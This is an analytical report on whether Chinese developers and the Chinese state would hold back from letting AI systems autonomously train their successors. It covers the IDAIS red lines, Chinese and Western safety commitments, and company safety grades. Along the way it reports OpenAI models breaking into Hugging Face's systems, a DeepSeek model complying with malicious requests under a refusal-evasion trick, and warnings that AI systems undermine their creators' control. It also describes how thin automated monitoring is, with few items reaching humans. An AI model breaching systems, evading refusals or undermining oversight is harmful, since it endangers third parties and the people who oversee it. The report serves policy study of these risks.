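# Whether Chinese AI developers and the Chinese state would hold back from letting AI systems train their successors

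## The claim that a less careful rival would go ahead anyway

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) already use their AI systems to do part of the work of building new ones. If they keep handing over more of this work, they move towards recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which each AI system helps to build a more capable successor, which then does the same. No company has got that far. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, warned in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that RSI could come sooner than most institutions are ready for and might raise the risk of people losing control over AI systems.

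A standard objection to limiting this kind of research is that if American companies held back, a rival with weaker safeguards would carry on and overtake them, and the world would get the same technology from a less careful developer. The rival is usually assumed to be China. The objection may well be right, but it depends on what particular companies, officials and Party leaders would do, and they have signed statements, published plans and written rules that bear on that question.

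### What counts as training a successor

In autonomous successor training, an AI system designs and runs the training of a new model of similar or greater ability without a human approving the decisive steps. Most of what AI systems do in AI research today, including some work that sounds dramatic, falls well short of this.

In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of software errors at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand. The engineer overseeing the work guessed that it would have taken a person four years, but it was still routine use, because the engineer was in charge throughout. Claude also runs experiments. Anthropic gives each new Claude model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 managed roughly a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview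 managed about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Although Claude is working on training code here, Anthropic's staff set the goal and the measure of success in advance, so this is routine use too.

A harder case also comes from Anthropic, which gave a group of Claude agents (AI systems that work through long tasks on their own) an open problem in AI safety: whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97% of the gap between the worst and best expected results, compared with 23% for two human researchers working for about a week. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models. The work did not produce a successor, but it is easy to see how a few more steps of this sort would.

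Epoch AI, a research organisation, has a scale that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the top level as a system that finds a problem, works out what needs doing, develops and tests a solution, and deploys it with no human involved. In training, that would mean an AI system choosing the design and the data, launching the run, judging the result and putting the new model to work on the next one. Der Spiegel (2026) reports a simpler test, under which a truly self-learning system would need only the instruction to develop a superintelligence and would break the job down by itself.

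OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides a usable list of the decisive steps. According to the company, its people still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. If an AI system took over all of these steps, we would have crossed the line.

To "forgo" successor training could mean any of three things. A country or company could decide never to build a system that trains its successor. It could build one but require a person to approve the decisive steps. Or it could wait until some condition is met, such as proof that the system is safe. People who argue about whether China would hold back often fail to distinguish these, though China could easily refuse the first and accept the second.

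The second is also vaguer than it looks. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that about 30,000 AI agents were at work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. An automated monitor checked every action before it went through and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and about 50 of those reached a human. This may be sensible at that scale, but it means that "a human must approve" has little content until somebody says what the human has to approve and how much of it they must understand.

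### The premise in its proponents' words

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, contains the plainest version of the premise. Under earlier versions, Anthropic had committed to bring the risk from its own models down to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. It withdrew that commitment in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February. It argued that if one developer paused while others pressed on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

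In an appendix, Anthropic turns the argument into conditions for delaying development. They apply to "highly capable" models, which for AI research means models that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development for as long as it takes to make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level has contained the risk, but has not yet matched them itself.

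That leaves out the case people worry about, a close competitor with weak safeguards. Anthropic has not promised to delay in that case, although Anthropic (2026) clarified in April, with version 3.1, that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from a research organisation that studies AI governance, describes a second justification for rewriting the policy, besides rivals. Under the old policy, crossing a capability threshold would have triggered very costly measures or even a pause, which gave Anthropic a motive not to declare that it had crossed one.

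Anthropic names no country when it makes this argument. Its policy paper *2028*, published in May 2026, discusses China directly and sets out two scenarios for the year 2028, one with a commanding American lead and one with Chinese developers roughly level with American ones. According to Anthropic, China is the only country besides the United States with well-funded and highly talented laboratories pursuing frontier AI. Anthropic expects that in a close race, firms on both sides would rush out models without prudent safety measures, and governments would put off rules for fear of falling behind.

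Anthropic bases its claim that a rival would be "less careful" on a handful of figures. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025, and none had disclosed tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an American government body, found that a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round a model's refusals, compared with 8% for American models.

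These differences matter, but they concern misuse by outsiders and publishing test results. A company could be sloppy about malicious requests and still keep a person in charge of every training run, or the other way round. When Anthropic discusses self-improvement in the paper, it says that frontier models will help build their own successors, so an advantage in computing power will compound. That is a reason to want the lead, but it is very weak evidence about whether a Chinese laboratory would let a model train its successor unsupervised.

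Anthropic also competes with the laboratories it is describing, and accuses them of copying American models. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, from the ChinAI newsletter, likens the company's policy writing to religious doctrine in its unwillingness to consider contrary evidence. Even a reader who rejects that comparison has reason to want the premise broken into claims small enough to check.

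### Three claims inside the premise

For the premise to work as an objection to limits, all of the following have to be true:

1. The rival is close enough to matter.
2. The rival would not restrain itself.
3. The rival's choice does not depend on what the American side does.

Each can be false even if the other two are true. The first depends on the size of the lead, which Anthropic puts at several months or more for American models. A leader might pause just as its system becomes able to double the pace of progress, while a rival six months behind continues at the ordinary pace. For six months the rival would only be closing the gap. After that it would have such a system too, and if it used it, every further month of the pause would put it two months of ordinary progress ahead. A four-month delay would therefore use up most of the leader's margin but leave it ahead, even if the rival had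 no scruples. A two-year delay would lose it the lead if the rival used its system. This calculation leaves out theft and copying, which would shorten the time the leader could safely pause. Anthropic accepts that a large enough lead leaves room for delay, since its own promise to delay applies precisely when it is well ahead.

If the second claim is false, the rival holds back regardless of what others do (unilateral restraint). Its leaders might do this because they fear losing control of the technology or because they want a person answerable for every system. They could act on either motive without an agreement with Washington.

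The third claim is the one people most often leave unstated. A rival might practise conditional restraint, refusing to stop alone but stopping if others verifiably did the same. Racing, or at least guarding the lead, may be sensible against a rival that will never stop, but racing could lose the better outcome if the rival would stop on terms.

Anthropic's own position is conditional restraint. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the company's June essay argues that a pause by one laboratory would only change who leads, and that the world lacks a verifiable way for laboratories in several countries to slow down together. In *2028*, Anthropic argues that safety talks with China go best when America has a large advantage. If that is right, Chinese behaviour does depend on what America does, but through the size of America's lead. A large lead could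 also have the opposite effect, since the side that is falling behind may have the most reason to refuse a freeze. Either way, the third claim looks doubtful as a general rule.

Two sides that would each stop if the other did, but that cannot check on each other, will both keep going. To an outsider, each looks exactly like the reckless rival in the other's argument. So a Chinese company's decision to push ahead with automated research counts against unilateral restraint, but is almost no evidence about whether the company would stop if its rivals did.

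### How careful the American side is

Calling a rival "less careful" compares it with American developers, whose own practices changed quickly in 2026. Raj reports that Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development as of August, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic does not find Claude working fully autonomously in any of the areas it measured. The company made these measurements itself, from internal messages and documents.

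OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, and that it was making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026) explains the second as a system that could set its own research questions. OpenAI is more cautious in its own description ("under human supervision"). The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* describes a retreat from the fully autonomous researcher that OpenAI promised in autumn 2025 towards a "tandem" of people and machines. For now the agents still need plenty of help, as over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

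The clearest American statement on whether to pursue fully autonomous RSI comes from OpenAI's chief global affairs officer. Lehane (2026) wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that it is not happening today and that "we should not pursue it unless and until it can be done safely." This position would delay fully autonomous RSI, with OpenAI judging when the delay ends. Three days earlier, the company's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), wrote in *An Alien Mind* that OpenAI steers its research towards RSI because it believes "it is the only way to remain at the frontier of AI research". He added that he did not think a great acceleration was the right choice for the field as a whole, and that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until developers had shared safety standards. The pressure he describes would exist between two companies in San Francisco even without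 a Chinese rival.

After its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a startup, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for success, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. The pause came after the damage, but it sharply cut the computing power going into such training. A later restriction had less effect. On 7 August OpenAI confined work on its new Astra model to more secure environments because of its possible hacking abilities. Over the following week the computing power going to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but an increase for other models offset about 85% of that fall. OpenAI says the pattern is consistent with researchers moving their work elsewhere. The size of that offset probably matters to anyone hoping to verify a pause in either country.

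No national law enforces any of this. Lehane, who argues for federal rules, concedes that frontier laboratories largely set their own rules for frontier risks. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for regulation and a broader slowdown, President Trump dismissed the fears as "a hoax" and rejected new rules, according to Ghaffary in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. So the standard against which China might be "less careful" is fairly modest. American companies are automating their research as fast as they can supervise it, and they themselves interpret their promise to stop.

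### Who would have to hold back in China

Anthropic's *2028* describes Chinese laboratories as under the "jurisdiction and control" of the Chinese Communist Party. That is a fair description of who could stop them, but it does not show that they all want the same thing or that anyone has told them what to do about self-improvement. Private companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax train many of the country's best-known models and have customers and investors to satisfy. State-backed laboratories, above all Shanghai AI Laboratory, do research and write about its risks. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of the internet, data and AI, makes rules that companies must obey. The Party leadership can overrule all of them. Senior scientists often work in or advise these institutions, but they generally sign international statements as individuals.

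The weight of any piece of evidence therefore depends on who is speaking and what power they have over a training run. It also depends on whether they address self-improvement specifically, since a promise of "safe and controllable" AI is compatible with almost anything. It matters too whether anything binds them, such as a law, a penalty or a published rule that outsiders can check, and whether they do what they say.

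The American statements are a useful first test of the four questions. Lehane speaks for a company that can stop its own training, and he addresses RSI by name. Nothing outside OpenAI binds it to what he said. Its practice is mixed, since it did pause in July but still has an automated researcher scheduled for 2028. A Chinese company with the same four answers would not have shown that it would forgo successor training, but it would be hard to call that company less careful than OpenAI.

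## The scientists' red line on self-improvement

The clearest rule with Chinese signatories against AI systems autonomously training their successors comes from scientists. In March 2024, Chinese and Western researchers, policy experts and executives met for two days in Beijing for the second of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series that had begun near Oxford the previous October. Twenty-four people signed a list of five "red lines", things that no AI system should ever do. One concerns self-improvement, and the other four concern seeking power, helping to design weapons of mass destruction, carrying out serious cyberattacks, and deceiving the system's own designers or regulators.

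### What the clause forbids

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) states that no AI system "should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human ...". This covers both making exact copies and "creating new AI systems of similar or greater abilities".

The second part matters most, because AI models do not usually improve by rewriting themselves. Developers train a new model, with new parameters, and leave the old one unchanged. A rule against self-modification alone would not have covered a model that trained a far more capable successor. The word "similar" matters too, because an AI system that produced thousands of models as capable as itself would be hard to control. The rule does not cover weaker models, so Anthropic's exercise of having Claude speed up the training of a small model does not come close to breaking it.

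As written, the rule requires both human approval and human assistance, so it would forbid a fully automated training run even if everybody had consented to it. This makes it stricter than a rule that only requires a person to approve the decisive steps.

The signatories also wrote "should be able to", which concerns what a system could do, whether or not it does it. The organisers read it the same way. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), from FAR.AI, the research organisation that then housed the dialogues' organisers, describes a call to prohibit the development of systems that can autonomously replicate or improve. Taken literally, that would rule out building a model good enough at AI research to train its successor, even if nobody asked it to. A looser reading would allow such a model if it could not start a large training run until a person unlocked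 the computers. That is probably the only reading compatible with how leading developers now work.

### An engineer, a budget and 500 experiments

Suppose an engineer approves a budget and a goal, such as a model that programs better than the current one. AI agents then run 500 training experiments, keep what works, train a few full-sized candidates and choose one as the successor, without reporting back to the engineer until they have finished.

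The clause can be read either way on whether a human explicitly approved the successor. Authorising the whole project, knowing what it was for, could count as approval. It could also be argued that the engineer approved an attempt to build a successor but never the model that came out of it.

If most of the experiments use small models, as is common in AI research, the stricter answer doesn't require the engineer to approve all 500. Those models are weaker than the agents running them, and the clause covers only systems with "similar or greater abilities", which here means the full-sized candidates. If there are five of them, the engineer has five training runs to approve and one choice to make, which is manageable. Approving all 500 experiments at fifteen minutes each would take 125 hours, or about three working weeks, and the engineer would probably be clicking "yes" without reading long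 before the end. The drawback of approving only the full-sized candidates is that the agents will have settled most of the design during the small experiments, so the engineer may be approving something they only half understand.

It is harder to judge whether the agents had human "assistance", because the signatories did not define the word. The engineer supplied the money, the computers and the goal. If that counts as assistance, the word adds almost nothing to the rule, since a company's AI systems nearly always run on hardware that people have paid for. If assistance means that people must do some of the design work, the agents broke the rule, and would have done so even if the engineer had approved every step.

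They also did not say who the human is. An engineer with a deadline, a chief executive and a regulator would all qualify, and they might well decide differently. One way to settle this would be to use OpenAI's list of the decisions it reserves for its own people. In the example, the agents made at least two of those decisions, which results to pursue and whether to scale up, so they went too far by OpenAI's standard.

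Other parts of the statement help a little. Under the red line on deception, no system should consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines, so approval that the agents won with a misleading summary of their results presumably would not count. The signatories also wanted governments to register AI models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability. Developers would have to show, for instance with rigorous tests or mathematical proofs, that their systems will not cross a line. A regulator with those powers could at least make a company write down which steps a person approves. Otherwise the company decides that for itself, and the 500 experiments probably do not cross the red line on self-improvement.

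### Who signed

Going by the lists in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, 13 of the 24 signatories worked in China or had served its government. After the founding dialogue near Oxford, the next three took place in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. The last column shows who signed elsewhere.

| Signatory | Post in March 2024 | Other IDAIS statements signed, 2023–2025 |
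|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao | Turing Award winner; dean of Tsinghua University's Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences | Oxford, Venice, Shanghai |
| Ya-Qin Zhang | Dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research; former president of Baidu | Oxford, Venice, Shanghai |
| Xue Lan | Dean of Schwarzman College and head of the Institute for AI International Governance, both at Tsinghua | Venice, Shanghai |
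| Fu Ying | Former vice minister of foreign affairs | Venice, Shanghai |
| Zeng Yi | Researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences; member of a United Nations advisory body on AI | Oxford, Venice |
| Zhang Hongjiang | Founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI (BAAI) | Oxford, Venice |
| Huang Tiejun | Chairman of BAAI | None |
| Wang Zhongyuan | Director of BAAI | Venice |
| Yang Yaodong | Assistant professor at Peking University | Venice |
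| Zhang Peng | Chief executive of Zhipu AI | None |
| Li Hang | Head of research at ByteDance | None |
| Tian Tian | Chief executive of RealAI | Shanghai |
| Tian Suning | Chairman of China Broadband Capital, an investment firm | None |

Very few of the signatories could have stopped the training of a leading model. Zhang Peng of Zhipu (now Z.ai) could, because his company trains some of China's best-known models. Li Hang held a senior research post at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. *AI Safety in China #13*, a newsletter from the Beijing safety organisation Concordia AI, called both signatures notable because neither man had previously expressed much concern about the risks of the most advanced AI. It also pointed out that the statement was not binding and did not commit their companies to any concrete measure.

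Nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind signed the Beijing statement. BAAI co-hosted the meeting, so the guest list leaned Chinese, and Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, signed the Venice and Shanghai statements. But the Beijing statement is the only one that sets out a human-approval rule for self-improvement, and the executives who signed it came from Chinese AI companies. That doesn't fit the view that American developers are careful and Chinese ones careless.

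Some of the others were close to the state. Xue Lan advises the State Council, China's cabinet, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025). Fu Ying had been one of the country's most senior diplomats before she left office. BAAI's founding chairman and its two current leaders all signed.

It is unclear how strongly each signatory believed in the text. The signatories asked developers and governments to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Within about two weeks, Zhang Hongjiang was publicly recommending at least 10 or 15%, which Concordia AI still counted among the strongest remarks he had made. He also supported publishing models openly, with safety certification for all future models. Xue Lan argued that countries' obvious common interest in not losing control of AI could be a basis for global rules like those on civil aviation safety. Both men clearly took the danger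 seriously. But people often sign joint texts that go further than they would alone, and the red line on self-improvement may be another case.

On the second day the scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials and chief executives, including Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the AI company 01.AI. According to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, the officials "expressed enthusiasm about the consensus statement", and the discussion focused on the need for international cooperation. This account comes from the organisers, who had good reason to report a warm reception and did not say who the officials were or what they liked about the text. The reported enthusiasm does suggest that the subject was acceptable to discuss with Chinese officials, though it falls far short of an agreement to supervise training runs.

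### What became of the line after Beijing

At the first dialogue, in October 2023, the scientists called in general terms for coordinated action to prevent "uncontrolled frontier AI development". *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), published by CHAI, a research centre at Berkeley, describes this as a call for research and policies against unacceptable risks. The scientists issued the list of forbidden behaviours five months later in Beijing and promised to extend it at future meetings.

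The group met in Venice in September 2024 and focused on institutions instead. The signatories called AI safety a "global public good" and proposed international agreements for emergencies, safety guarantees from developers, and research into verifying what developers and states claim. Self-improvement remained a concern, now as one of the emergencies that international oversight would have to handle. Tobin, who reported on the meeting for the New York Times, quotes the law professor Gillian Hadfield, a signatory in both Beijing and Venice, on the possibility that models might start to "autonomously self-improve".

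In July 2025 the dialogue moved to Shanghai and concentrated on deception. According to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, the organisers' own summary, the scientists warned that some AI systems already undermine their creators' attempts to control them. They asked for "Global Verifiable Red Lines" and an international body to coordinate standards and checks. Asking for verifiable red lines improves on the Beijing dialogue, because an outsider cannot easily tell whether an engineer thought about a training run or just clicked a button. Any rule about human approval would therefore need records that someone else could inspect. However, the summary does not mention self-improvement by name.

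The Shanghai signatories included a co-founder of the large-model developer StepFun and two staff of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute. Two researchers from Shanghai AI Laboratory, which co-hosted the meeting, also signed. A year later, the laboratory published a research road map towards self-improving AI. Its director, Zhou Bowen, took part in the meeting but is not listed as a signatory.

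By the fifth dialogue, in London in 2026, the emphasis had moved to criminals and terrorists. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) describes a warning that people with minimal technical skill could gain some state-level hacking abilities within a year, and that biological misuse would soon follow. It lists loss of control over increasingly autonomous systems among the broader challenges ahead. Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang signed the declaration.

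The Beijing clause has lost prominence. None of the organisers' summaries of the later dialogues repeats the human-approval rule, though none withdraws it, and a summary may leave out a clause that the full text keeps. The timing is odd because AI systems training their successors was largely hypothetical in 2024, whereas by 2026, when the dialogues were concentrating on other matters, American companies were handing a growing share of their research to AI. The scientists may have judged that hackers and pathogens were more urgent, or that governments would find it easier to cooperate against outsiders than to limit their own laboratories. Either would be a sensible reason, but it would not help anyone who wants a limit on successor training.

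### Chinese names on later statements

Beijing signatories Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi also signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* in September 2025, which asked governments to reach an enforceable international agreement by the end of 2026. BAAI, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (which Zeng leads), the Shanghai AI Research Institute and Z.ai signed as organisations. Z.ai is the only leading Chinese model developer on the list, and a company's signature carries more weight than its chief executive's alone.

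However, Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* noted that the text does not specify what the red lines should be. The organisers gave a limit on self-improvement as one example but did not ask anyone to endorse it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also signed, and his company still steers its research towards recursive self-improvement. If his signature was compatible with that research, Z.ai's signature presumably did not restrict its work either.

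The superintelligence statement of October 2025 is much more specific. Its signatories want to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Yao signed it too, as did Ya-Qin Zhang, according to Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures*. Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* lists a "Peng Zhang" among the AI company executives. He could be the head of Z.ai, but the name is common and the newsletter gives no company.

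This is stricter than the Beijing clause in that a person's approval would not make it acceptable to build superintelligence. But it is weaker in that it covers only the end product, not the method, so a company could let its models train one successor after another and maintain at each step that the result was not yet superintelligent.

The statement that deals most directly with the question, AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), had been signed by 22 organisations and nine individuals as of 28 September, none of them recognisably Chinese. In the statement, published on 24 September during the UN General Assembly, a coalition of civil society groups urged governments to limit recursive self-improvement (RSI) until it can be done safely, using a common threshold verified independently of the companies.

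This is weak evidence, because the list was short and only four days old, and Bengio, Hinton and Russell were not on it either. Most of the organisations are Western advocacy groups that Chinese scientists have little to do with. Some of the Chinese scientists have also continued to speak out in settings where staying away might have been easier. On 30 April 2026, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi appeared at a public meeting on Capitol Hill, chaired by Senator Bernie Sanders, to warn about existential risks from AI and call for international cooperation (Tsinghua University, 2026).

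### Whether the signatures count for much

A sceptic would say that the signatories selected themselves. Researchers who worry about AI go to meetings about its dangers and sign statements there, so we cannot infer from 13 signatures what most of the Chinese engineers who train models think. Only a survey asking those engineers about automated training could establish that. The sceptic could add that nobody from DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax or Alibaba signed at any of the first four dialogues. Besides Zhang Peng and Li Hang, the only signatories from large model developers were Zhipu's chief scientist, Tang Jie, in Venice and the StepFun co-founder in Shanghai. Most of the other signatories were not running any model training that they could stop.

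This objection is right that the Beijing statement was never a promise by Chinese industry, but some signatories have influence of another kind. Xue Lan, besides his work for the State Council, takes part in the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), as do Yao and Fu Ying. China presents this network abroad as its AI safety institute. Zeng Yi, who leads the safety institute in Beijing, has developed the idea of red lines in his own research. Zeng, Guan and colleagues argue for constraining the people and organisations behind advanced AI as well as the systems themselves, which would partly settle who has to obey the red lines. People in such positions also seem unlikely to keep signing these texts, in Beijing and Shanghai as well as abroad, if the authorities objected.

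Official tolerance does not amount to official policy. The Carnegie Endowment describes CnAISDA as a coalition for representing China abroad and advising the government, and finds no sign that it is set up to test advanced models at home. CnAISDA's leaders have credibly claimed government support, but their exact relationship with the government is unclear. Zheng Nanning, the scientist who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, is not on any of the dialogues' lists up to that year.

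These scientists, then, can mostly influence what China says and might agree to internationally. Concordia AI took Xue Lan's 2024 remarks as a sign that Chinese diplomats might be open to international safety standards and bottom lines. The Beijing text suits international negotiation because its signatories offered the red lines as a way for countries to coordinate. They also wanted access to global markets to depend on each country's rules meeting a common standard. They asked governments to start registering large training runs immediately, without waiting for others, but they meant the human-approval rule to apply to everyone.

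The signatures are therefore fairly good evidence that conditional restraint has serious advocates with access to the Chinese government, but weak evidence that any Chinese laboratory would hold back alone. Z.ai is the best company to watch for that kind of restraint, because its chief executive signed the rule and the company has since made plans for models that train themselves.

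## The safety commitments signed by Chinese AI companies

Nobody from DeepSeek, MiniMax or Alibaba was on the scientists' lists, but all three companies have signed safety commitments. On 24 December 2024, 17 Chinese firms endorsed a text from the AI Industry Alliance (AIIA), a trade association with close ties to the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the industry ministry's think tank. Companies control their own training runs, so a promise from them could be much better evidence than a professor's signature, depending on what they promised.

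### What the 17 companies promised

The China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) lists 17 signatories, including most of the country's leading model developers: DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei, Zhipu (now Z.ai), MiniMax, 01.AI, and ByteDance through its cloud business, Volcano Engine. The other eight are SenseTime, Megvii, iFlytek, Fourth Paradigm, Ant, 360, and the AI or parent companies of two state telecoms operators, China Telecom and China Mobile. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, is not listed, but the alliance called these the "first companies to sign" and others may have joined since.

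They made six commitments:

| Commitment | What the company promises | Bearing on successor training |
|---|---|---|
| I. Organisation | Name a leader responsible for safety, set up a specialised team, define "realistic safety risk baselines", and manage risk throughout development and deployment | Covers development, but the company picks its own baselines |
| II. Testing | Have experts attack and test each model before its release or update | Applies before release, and says nothing of use inside the company |
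| III. Data | Protect training data from tampering, and protect users' data | None |
| IV. Infrastructure | Monitor the software and hardware that AI systems run on, and test them for weaknesses | Indirect, since secure computers are harder for a model to misuse |
| V. Transparency | Disclose safety measures and each model's abilities, limits and risks | No duty to disclose how much of the training AI systems ran |
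| VI. Research | Assess the risks of new applications such as agents and robots, and share the findings | Nearest to loss of control |

None of the six commitments mentions self-improvement, automated AI research or human approval of a training run. Loss of control comes up only in the last one, where companies promise to assess "potential biases, discrimination, or uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots. The text does not require a company that finds an uncontrollable element to stop what it is doing.

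DeepSeek could let an engineer's AI agents run 500 experiments and report back only once they had chosen a successor, and still keep all six commitments. It would need to have a safety team, protect its data and computers, test the new model before releasing it, describe the model's limits, and do some research on agents. Testing is the most useful safeguard here, but it comes too late, because a model that helps build its successor does that work inside the company, possibly long before any release.

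The commitments have no binding enforcement, as Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) points out, but CAICT followed up on them. It asked the companies to report by 15 March 2025 on how they had carried out the commitments, including how they organised their safety teams and which datasets they used for testing. It also encouraged the companies to share their methods for evaluating risk, and referred them to OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks. Concordia AI took this as a sign that CAICT was serious, and called the commitments the strongest collective position on safety that Chinese industry had yet taken.

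Voluntary texts from this alliance have also led to regulation before. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that recommendations and a self-discipline pledge from AIIA working groups in 2019 and 2020 laid the foundation for China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A clause about automated research would therefore have been a signal of where regulation was going, and its absence in 2024 is mildly discouraging.

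### The second round, and whether DeepSeek left

In July 2025, at the World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai, CAICT launched an expanded version of the commitments with Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Laboratory and a second government think tank. *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* (汪, 2025), a report on the Chinese technology site IT Home, lists two additions: increasing international cooperation on AI safety and guarding against the risks of frontier AI (the most advanced models). CAICT said it would work with the signatory companies on disclosure and testing.

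Neither heading names self-improvement. The heading on frontier risks could still cover it, judging by how CAICT uses the term elsewhere. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* describes a set of safety tests that CAICT released in February 2026, in which "frontier safety" includes self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. A company that read the 2025 commitment the same way would have to consider how it might lose control of its models, and self-improvement is one of the more obvious ways. This reading is generous, since AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* says that the new text put only "marginally more emphasis" on frontier risks.

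AI Frontiers also reports that DeepSeek was "conspicuously absent" from this second round, but Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which outside experts grade AI companies, lists DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba as signatories to the July 2025 text. Both accounts could be roughly right if the second round was mainly a plan for follow-up work, announced by research institutes, that started from the original 17 companies. It would be worrying if DeepSeek had rejected the new wording on frontier risks, but its absence from a launch is weak evidence of a change of mind, and neither account reports that it has publicly withdrawn from the 2024 commitments.

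### What Seoul asked for

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, are more demanding. Zhipu was the only Chinese developer of leading models among the sixteen initial signatories. MiniMax and 01.AI joined later, and Concordia AI counted three Chinese signatories in early 2025. DeepSeek and Alibaba have not signed. The organisers had approached other Chinese companies before the summit, and Singer warns against assuming that those that didn't sign were uninterested.

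Each signatory agreed to publish a safety framework. The framework has to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it, and explain what the company will do if a model crosses them. Outsiders should be able to work out whether a model has crossed a threshold. Signatories also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

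Because the Seoul commitment applies to developing models, it is the only company promise with Chinese signatories that could stop a training run. But each company chooses its own thresholds, and the text doesn't require a threshold for automated research.

Among American companies, Anthropic's framework sets a threshold for automated AI research, and Google DeepMind's sets one for models that accelerate machine-learning research and another for models that automate it. OpenAI's framework also covers AI research, and its safeguards at the highest level, "Critical", include halting development. Z.ai has not published a framework, so outsiders cannot look up whether it has set such a threshold or how high it is.

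AI Frontiers found in 2025 that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the Seoul commitments. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which covers evidence up to 3 June 2026, lists Z.ai as still having no published safety framework two years after signing. The Index does not cover MiniMax or 01.AI, so for those two companies this report relies on the 2025 assessment.

This failure is not unique to Chinese companies, since the French company Mistral also signed at Seoul and has not published a framework. But the task is clearly manageable, since at least 12 companies had published frameworks by November 2025, more than twice as many as at the start of that year, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). Shanghai AI Laboratory, which did not sign at Seoul, published one in July 2025, so Z.ai has a Chinese example to copy.

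### How outsiders grade the companies

For the Summer 2026 edition of the Index, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. They worked from public documents and from a survey, which Z.ai answered and DeepSeek and Alibaba did not. Each expert gave letter grades against fixed standards, and the institute averaged them on a scale where an A is worth 4 and an F nothing. These are the results for the American and Chinese companies, with the three areas closest to the question of successor training:

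| Company | Overall score | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | C+ | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 (D-) | F | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D-) | F | D- | F |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | F | F | F |

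The American companies average 1.78 on the Index and the Chinese ones 0.74, which supports the view that Chinese developers are on the whole less careful. The gap between the countries is smaller than the gap within the United States, where Anthropic scores four times as high as xAI. Z.ai and Alibaba both score higher than xAI overall, and higher than Meta on "current harms", which includes safety benchmarks and known incidents.

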